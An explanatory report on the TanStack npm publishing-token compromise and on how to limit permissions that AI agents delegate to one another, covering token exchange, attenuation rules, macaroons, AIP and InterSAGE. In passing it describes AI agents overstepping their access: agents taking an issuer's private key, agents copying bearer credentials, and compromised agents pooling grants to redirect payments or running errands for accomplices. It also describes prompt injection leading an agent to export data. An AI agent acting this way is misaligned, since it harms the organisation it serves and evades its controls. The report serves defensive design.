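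TanStack's *Postmortem* confirms that the attacker got publishing tokens from the build system. On the morning of 11 May, the attacker planted malicious code in stored files that the release process would later reuse. At 19:15 UTC, a maintainer merged an unrelated change, which started the release process and ran the malicious code. The code obtained a token and began publishing at 19:20. The official publishing step never ran, because the project's tests had failed. A second release run let the attacker publish another batch of packages at 19:26. By then npm had accepted 84 malicious versions of 42 packages.

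No one had stolen an npm token or altered the release process. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), a copy of the project's security advisory in a public database of software flaws, also states that npm authenticated the releases through TanStack's legitimate configuration. According to the postmortem, the weakness was that releases were not individually reviewed, so "any code path in the workflow can mint a publish-capable token."

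A shorter lifetime would not have prevented this. The malicious code ran where the build system issued tokens, so it could use each one immediately and get another during the next run. But trusted publishing probably shortened the attack. The attacker apparently did not get a permanent npm token from TanStack, and the maintainers had removed the planted files by about 21:30. With a permanent token, the attacker might have kept publishing from elsewhere until somebody revoked it.

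The malicious releases outlasted the tokens that published them. npm doesn't let a project withdraw a package that other packages depend on, so TanStack had to ask npm's security staff to remove most of the releases, which left them available to install for hours longer. Each installation could steal cloud credentials, code-hosting tokens and private keys from the user's machine. The malware also published infected versions of other packages that the victim maintained. According to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026), it spread to packages from the software company UiPath and others. A token that may have lasted only minutes therefore gave the attackers a way to steal many longer-lived credentials.

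TanStack proposes either manual review before a release or a check that each release comes from the expected step of the process. Both would restrict who can get a token, regardless of how long it lasts. In October 2026, npm put a time limit on the right to obtain tokens. Smith (2026) reports in *npm Puts a 48-Hour Clock on Unused Trusted Publishing Configurations* that a new configuration now expires unless the project successfully publishes with it within 48 hours. This removes forgotten permissions but presumably would not have stopped the attack on TanStack, because its configuration was in use.

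An attacker with the issuer's private key, such as the one agents took at Hugging Face, can forge tokens without running code at the issuer. Because the issuer has no record of the forged tokens, it can't revoke them one by one. It has to withdraw the key, which also invalidates honest agents' tokens, and wait for verifiers to discard their cached copies of the public key. With VCs, the attacker could also forge a status list showing that the credential hasn't been revoked, and supply it with the credential, if the issuer signs both with the same key. The W3C standard allows a different issuer for the list, which would prevent this as long as the two issuers keep their keys separate.

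### The credential that Grafana missed

Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was one of the companies that ran the malicious packages. Its case shows that expiry can be useful and that it is hard to revoke everything an attacker may have. According to the company's *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the malicious code ran on its build machines at 19:21 UTC on 11 May and leaked credentials. The company replaced the credentials it believed the attacker had taken, but missed one.

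Somebody first used that credential at 07:21 on 14 May, 60 hours after the leak. The attacker began copying Grafana's code repositories that afternoon and later demanded a ransom, which the company refused to pay. The security team learned of the demand on the morning of 16 May, and by 19:33 that day it had suspended all the affected credentials it knew of. It completed the final list of affected secrets only on the evening of 17 May, six days after the leak.

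If the missed credential had expired within a day, it would have stopped working before its first recorded use, and Grafana would not have had to find it. The attacker might have acted sooner, but would have had to use the credential before the next evening. Grafana has since introduced a service that gives its software short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens. The company's investigation, which the security firm Mandiant corroborated, found no access to customers' production systems.

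Revoking a stolen token can also trigger further damage. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages* reports the security company Wiz's analysis of a program that the Mini Shai-Hulud malware installed on developers' machines. The program checked every 60 seconds whether a stolen GitHub token still worked, and could try to delete the user's files if the token had been revoked. The Hacker News adds that the program also sent GitHub tokens to the attackers again, so replacing a token on an infected machine could give them the new one. Responders therefore have to isolate the machine before they revoke its tokens, and issue replacements only to a clean machine.

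## How can delegation be limited when agents pass permissions on?

Agents often give part of a task to other agents, which then need permission to do that part. A company can require every permission an agent passes on to be narrower than the one it came from, and services can check this in a fraction of a second. This rule limits what a single chain of agents can do, but not what an agent can do with permissions from several chains. It doesn't work at all if agents can copy each other's credentials.

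### Impersonation and delegation

Suppose Alice, who runs a company's purchasing department, wants an agent to read the department's invoices. The quickest way is to give the agent her own access token, but the invoice system will then treat the agent's requests as hers, which is called impersonation. With delegation, the agent instead gets a credential that names both Alice, whose permission it uses, and the agent itself.

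Impersonation is common because ordinary OAuth is poorly suited to agents. Otsuka and colleagues explain that OAuth assumes a person is present to consent and that one application then calls one service. Developers who use it unchanged for agents end up letting the agent replay its user's token or giving it an API key with far too much access.

Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) describes the problems that arise when an agent uses the credentials of its user, Alice. If a malicious web page leads the agent to export a customer list, the export appears in the logs under Alice's name. The agent can do everything Alice can do, even if she only wanted it to read a calendar. The company also can't revoke the agent's access without revoking hers.

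The standard way to get a delegated token is token exchange, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, specify under the number RFC 8693. The agent sends the issuing server Alice's token and proof of its own identity, and the server returns a new token. The new token might contain these fields:

```
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" },
  "aud": "invoices.example",
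  "scope": "invoices:read"
}
```

The first field is the subject, Alice, and the second is the actor, the agent working for her. The server can also narrow the scope during the exchange, so that the agent can read invoices but not pay them. The standard also covers impersonation tokens, which have no "act" field. Token Protocol Explorer notes that they can't be distinguished from tokens the user obtained directly.

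If the purchasing agent hands the work to a second agent, another exchange can put one actor inside the other:

```
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": {
    "sub": "invoice-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer actor is the agent now making the request, and the inner one is the agent that delegated to it. Under the standard, earlier actors are for information only, so services don't base access decisions on them. The standard also doesn't define how to check that the recorded chain is genuine. Darinor describes an attack reported to the OAuth working group in February 2026, in which a compromised agent submits a subject's token from one delegation with an actor's token from another, and the server signs a new token for a chain of delegation that never happened.

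One draft would counter this by requiring a signed receipt for every step. Another, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), addresses the more basic problem that existing standards have no consistent way to represent actors across token types.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) proposes using three tokens to link a person more strongly to an agent. The first is the ordinary identity token that Alice gets when she logs in. The second identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities, its limitations and its relationships to other systems. The third is a delegation token, which Alice signs and which contains references to the other two, such as their hashes. A service checks all three before it grants access. Because the delegation token refers to both identities, an attacker can't use it with a different agent's identity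 token. The agent may still need to pass on some of its permission, and a service then has to check how much it has passed on.

### The attenuation rule

A grant can be written as (A, m, t, d), where A is the set of permitted actions, m the spending limit, t the expiry time and d the number of further times the permission may pass to another agent. Attenuation requires a child grant (A′, m′, t′, d′) to satisfy four conditions:

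- A′ ⊆ A, so the child has no action that its parent lacks
- m′ ≤ m
- t′ ≤ t
- 0 ≤ d′ < d

In this invented chain, a company's purchasing agent delegates the buying of stationery, and the stationery agent delegates the buying of paper:

| Granted by | Granted to | Actions | Limit | Expiry | Remaining depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Purchasing agent | Buy, read invoices | €500 | 12:00 | 2 |
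| Purchasing agent | Stationery agent | Buy | €100 | 11:00 | 1 |
| Stationery agent | Paper agent | Buy | €50 | 10:30 | 0 |

The paper agent now orders €45 of paper from a shop and presents all three grants. The shop proceeds as follows:

1. It checks the company's signature on the first grant.
2. It checks that the recipient of each grant signed the next one.
3. It compares each grant with its parent under the four conditions.
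4. It asks the paper agent to prove that it holds the key named in the last grant.
5. It checks that the order is within the last grant's limits.

Suppose an attacker takes over the stationery agent and has it write a €200 grant for an accomplice. The grant's signature is valid, because the stationery agent used its own key. But €200 is more than the €100 in the parent grant, so the shop rejects the chain at the third step. If the stationery agent instead changed its own limit from €100 to €200, the purchasing agent's signature would no longer match the grant. The paper agent can't delegate at all, because a child of its grant would need a depth below zero.

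Since no step can widen a permission, the last grant in a chain cannot exceed the first. The depth must fall at every step because otherwise agents could pass the same permission on forever. Zhou applies this strict rule in the certificates that bind an agent to its tools. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of a widely used login standard, also forbids agents from delegating more than they have, but makes a maximum chain length optional.

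A depth limit doesn't restrict how many agents receive grants at each level. The purchasing agent could give €100 each to ten agents, and each of those could give €50 each to ten more. The 100 agents at the end could spend €5,000 between them, ten times the original limit, even though every chain passes the shop's checks. If the company meant €500 as a total, it also needs the kind of shared spending record described earlier, with one balance for all grants that descend from the first.

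### Restrictions that a holder can add but not remove

The purchasing agent could ask an issuer to make each narrower credential, but the issuer would have to be available. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a credential that its holder can narrow without the issuer. The design starts from web cookies, which are easy to deploy but easy to steal and broad in what they permit. A macaroon adds caveats, which restrict when, how and by whom it may be used.

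The construction relies on HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short tag. Someone without the key can neither compute the tag nor work backwards from it to the key. The service that issues the macaroon has a secret key k and computes the first tag. Each new caveat then uses the previous tag as its key:

```
t0 = HMAC(k,  "macaroon 731")
t1 = HMAC(t0, "amount at most 100 euros")
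t2 = HMAC(t1, "expires at 10:30")
```

Suppose the purchasing agent has the macaroon with tag t0. It adds both caveats and sends the stationery agent the identifier, the caveats and t2, but neither of the earlier tags. The stationery agent can use t2 to add a third caveat. It can't remove the expiry time, because it would need t1, which it can't calculate from t2. The service recomputes every tag, starting from k, and compares the last one with the tag it received. It then checks that the request satisfies every caveat.

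A compromised stationery agent could add the caveat "amount at most 200 euros", but the €100 caveat would still apply. Similarly, a macaroon with several expiry times stops working at the earliest one (Madden, 2024). A service that uses macaroons can therefore safely accept the extra caveat, whereas the shop in the previous example had to detect and reject a widened grant.

Checking a macaroon requires the secret key that created it, so Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, objects that every verifier could forge macaroons. This hardly matters if the issuer is the only verifier, as with an ordinary cookie, but a company would be unwise to give its key to fifty suppliers. The objection applies only to the HMAC version. According to López-Alt (2013), in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*, Birgisson and colleagues also outlined a version based on certificates. Madden's more practical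 objection is that macaroons have no formal standard.

### Two designs for agents

The Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), which Prakash proposed in March 2026, uses public keys so that any service can check a token without being able to forge one. An AIP token for a chain of agents is a series of signed blocks. The person or system that starts the task signs the first block, which sets the permitted tools, a budget, an expiry time and a maximum number of delegations. To delegate, an agent adds a block with narrower limits, the recipient's identity and a reason for delegating, then signs the block with its own key.

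In one of Prakash's examples, a user's system permits search and email, with a $5 budget and a half-hour expiry. A coordinating agent passes only the search permission and $1 to a research agent, and gives a query about climate policy as the reason. The search service checks the whole chain before it answers. The research agent can then add a final block that records the cost and a hash of the result, though this is only the agent's own account of what it did.

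Prakash tried 100 times to widen a grant by adding tools, raising the budget or extending the expiry time, and the software rejected every attempt. In a broader test, Prakash ran six kinds of attack 100 times each, and AIP stopped every attempt. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds but missed excessive delegation and delegation without a stated reason.

These results show that the software follows its rules, which is useful but limited evidence of security. Repeating an attack 100 times adds little evidence when the software makes the same check each time. Ordinary tokens failed to stop two attacks because they have no delegation limit and no field for stating a reason. That field does little to restrain a compromised agent, which can write a plausible false reason.

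AIP doesn't solve the problem of the 100 agents with €50 each. Prakash describes the budget in a token as a limit for that token and leaves the system that runs the agents to track their total spending.

*InterSAGE* applies attenuation to W3C verifiable credentials (VCs), a different format from AIP's tokens. Each agent has a VC, signed by a central registry, that sets the maximum permissions the agent can ever have. A trusted component called the kernel keeps the agent's private key. When an agent wants to create a child agent, the kernel checks that the child's permissions are a subset of the parent's and that the delegation chain is not too deep. The child's credential can't outlast its parent's.

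*InterSAGE* starts narrowing permissions before an agent runs. The developer declares the maximum permissions the agent could need, and the company that deploys it chooses a subset. An attacker who takes over the company's account can't grant more than the developer declared, whereas an attacker who controls the first signer of an AIP token can grant anything that signer may grant. The benefit depends on developers declaring narrow limits, and a developer who wants to sell the same agent to many companies has a reason to declare broad ones.

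When two existing agents work together, *InterSAGE* gives their session only the permissions that both of them have. If one can buy goods and read invoices and the other can buy goods and arrange deliveries, the session covers only buying goods. This prevents the agents from pooling their permissions in a session, but it is awkward because agents often seek each other out for things they can't do themselves. *InterSAGE* is a position paper without performance measurements, so it isn't yet clear how well the design would work.

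### The cost of checking a chain

Saavedra Martinez (2026), in *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration*, measured how long a service takes to check chains of different lengths. In this design, an agent presents VCs together with a chain of separate delegation grants, each no broader than the one before. The prototype handled 1,200 requests on a single workstation:

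| Grants in the chain | Requests | Mean time for verification | Mean total time | Median total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 286 | 7.15 ms | 36.60 ms | 21.71 ms |
| 1 | 323 | 17.53 ms | 47.09 ms | 33.58 ms |
| 2 | 312 | 40.89 ms | 73.03 ms | 44.18 ms |
| 3 | 279 | 51.28 ms | 78.37 ms | 44.18 ms |

Each further grant added about 14 milliseconds on average, but the figures are fairly rough. The medians for two and three grants are identical to a hundredth of a millisecond, which suggests that the timing was coarse or the test requests were very similar. The prototype also left out the cryptographic check for one of its two VC formats and read all its data from local files. A real service fetching keys and revocation lists over a network would probably be slower.

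Saavedra Martinez also tested an optional check that compares each chain with a record on a blockchain, to show that the chain has not changed since it was registered. The test used a local file instead of a real blockchain. Delegated requests took 77.79 milliseconds on average with this check and 53.30 milliseconds without it.

Other prototypes were much faster. Prakash's Python software took 0.11 milliseconds to check a token with no delegations and 0.45 milliseconds to check one with five. Zhou measured 0.07 milliseconds for a chain of two certificates and 0.16 milliseconds for a chain of five. These tests mostly timed the cryptography and the comparison of limits, while Saavedra Martinez timed a complete web service. That probably explains most of the difference.

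Even the longest of these times is short compared with the time a language model needs. Prakash ran a coordinating agent and a specialist on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash ten times, and AIP accounted for about 2.4 milliseconds of an average 2.7 seconds. Each delegation also adds only 340–380 bytes to the token. Computing time is therefore a poor reason not to check delegation chains. Getting every service to understand and enforce the same grants is probably harder.

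### Narrow grants from two parents

Attenuation compares a grant with its own parent, so it can't detect a dangerous combination of grants from different parents. Suppose a company's correspondence agent answers letters from suppliers. The accounts agent lets it read invoices so that it can answer questions about late payments, and the supplier-records agent lets it change bank details so that it can record new account numbers. The correspondence agent now has both permissions, although neither of the agents that granted them does.

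Each parent gives the correspondence agent narrower permissions than its own, but together these permissions let the agent find the largest unpaid invoice and redirect the payment, which neither parent could do alone. If P₁ and P₂ are the parents' permissions and S₁ and S₂ are the permissions they pass on, attenuation guarantees that S₁ ⊆ P₁ and S₂ ⊆ P₂. But the correspondence agent has S₁ ∪ S₂, which may not be a subset of either P₁ or P₂.

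If both chains start with the same company, the agent still can't do more than the company itself is allowed to do. This limit does little to protect a company that deliberately kept the two permissions separate.

Zhou proposes that verifiers evaluate each agent's credentials in isolation, so that a request succeeds only if a single agent's own certificate chain supports it. A group of agents can then reach exactly what its members could reach individually. For example, an issuer would be unable to combine one agent's buying credential with another's credential for bank details to grant payment approval. Spera's finding that two harmless agents can become dangerous together doesn't contradict this, because Spera considered rules that accept several credentials as joint evidence, which Zhou's proposal forbids.

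A company could apply the same idea to the correspondence agent by requiring that a single chain justify each request. The agent could still redirect the payment, because it can read the invoices under one chain and change the bank details under the other, and each request passes. Evaluating chains separately prevents agents from combining credentials to gain a new permission, but it doesn't prevent them from combining the permissions they already have. Separate evaluation would also block legitimate procedures in which an issuer needs two pieces of evidence.

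The company could instead forbid any agent to have both permissions. Whoever grants the second permission would then have to know about the first, and a compromised agent won't disclose it. A central register of grants would solve this, but macaroons and AIP let agents delegate offline, without telling anybody else. This is convenient, but it conflicts with any rule about which permissions an agent may combine.

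A reasonable compromise is to register only the grants that belong to a forbidden combination. The supplier-records system could refuse any grant to change bank details that isn't in the register, and the invoice system could do the same for grants to read invoices. The register would accept only one of these two grants for the correspondence agent. Agents could still delegate other permissions offline, such as the right to buy paper. As with other limits on individual agents, the register has to count an agent and its descendants as one agent.

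Vamosi (2020), writing for a vendor of identity software, gives an example of a single credential that restricts a combination of actions. The credential, a macaroon, contains a caveat that forbids its user from performing two particular actions on the same account within five minutes. The service has to remember the first action to enforce the caveat. An agent could get around the caveat by waiting six minutes, and it wouldn't apply if the agent had a separate macaroon for each action.

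The company could also give each parent its own correspondence agent, much as it could separate reading invoices from placing orders. Both AIP and *InterSAGE* support child agents that receive new keys when their parent creates them. This is probably the best solution here, because answering questions about payments and recording new account numbers are separate jobs. As before, the company would have to restrict what the two agents can tell each other.

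### Copying as delegation without permission

All these limits work only when an agent passes a permission on by making a new grant. An agent with a bearer credential can send a copy instead, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board in July 2026. The recipient gets the whole permission. Copying doesn't reduce any spending limit or the remaining delegation depth, and nothing records who received the copy.

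López-Alt notes that macaroons in their basic form are bearer credentials. An honest agent will add caveats before passing one on, but a compromised agent can leave them out. AIP has a similar weakness even though its tokens name their recipients. Prakash acknowledges that the token alone doesn't stop someone who captures it from using it until it expires, so AIP relies on encrypted connections and one-time values for protection.

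Key binding makes such copies useless. With DPoP, described earlier, the service checks the agent's key at every request, whereas with mutual TLS it checks the key when the agent opens an encrypted connection. Websites normally prove their identity to visitors at this point, but here the agent also presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The issuer puts a fingerprint of that certificate in the token, and the service refuses the token if it arrives over a connection made with a different certificate. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* recommends mutual TLS or a comparable method for authenticating agents, and advises against shared secrets.

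A macaroon can become key-bound too. According to Madden, a caveat can restrict a macaroon to the holder of a particular key. The purchasing agent could therefore add a caveat naming the stationery agent's public key before it sends the macaroon. Because nobody can remove the caveat, anyone who copies the macaroon afterwards would also need the stationery agent's private key to use it.

In the chain for buying paper, suppose the paper agent sends its €50 grant to an accomplice. The shop asks for proof that the accomplice holds the key named in the grant, and the accomplice can't provide it. The paper agent can't make a new grant for the accomplice either, because its own grant has a remaining depth of zero.

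### An agent that runs errands for another

The accomplice can still ask the paper agent to place the order itself. The paper agent signs the request with its own key and passes the shop's reply back. Every check succeeds because the right agent is using the right key for a permitted purchase. A depth of zero prevents an agent from handing over its permission, but the agent can still use that permission on somebody else's behalf. In a confused-deputy attack, someone tricks an agent into doing this, whereas here the compromised agent cooperates.

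*InterSAGE* keeps the private key in the kernel, where the agent can request signatures but can't read the key. This makes it harder for a compromised agent to give an accomplice both the key and the token, which would let the accomplice act without the agent's further help. But *InterSAGE* excludes the misuse of authorised permissions from its scope, and Prakash excludes collusion between agents that stay within their limits.

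Key binding is still worthwhile because the accomplice depends on the paper agent for every request. If the company suspends the paper agent, the accomplice loses access too, whereas copies of a bearer credential could keep working in places the company doesn't know about. Investigators can also use the shop's records to trace the orders to the agent that placed them, though not to the accomplice behind them.

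The company can make it harder for an accomplice to use the paper agent for errands by restricting who may send that agent messages. It can also have the component that holds the key check each request against the company's list of open orders before signing. The component would then refuse to sign an order for a phone that the accomplice wanted. If the component also checked the delivery address, the accomplice could at most have the paper agent order paper that the company had already decided to buy.
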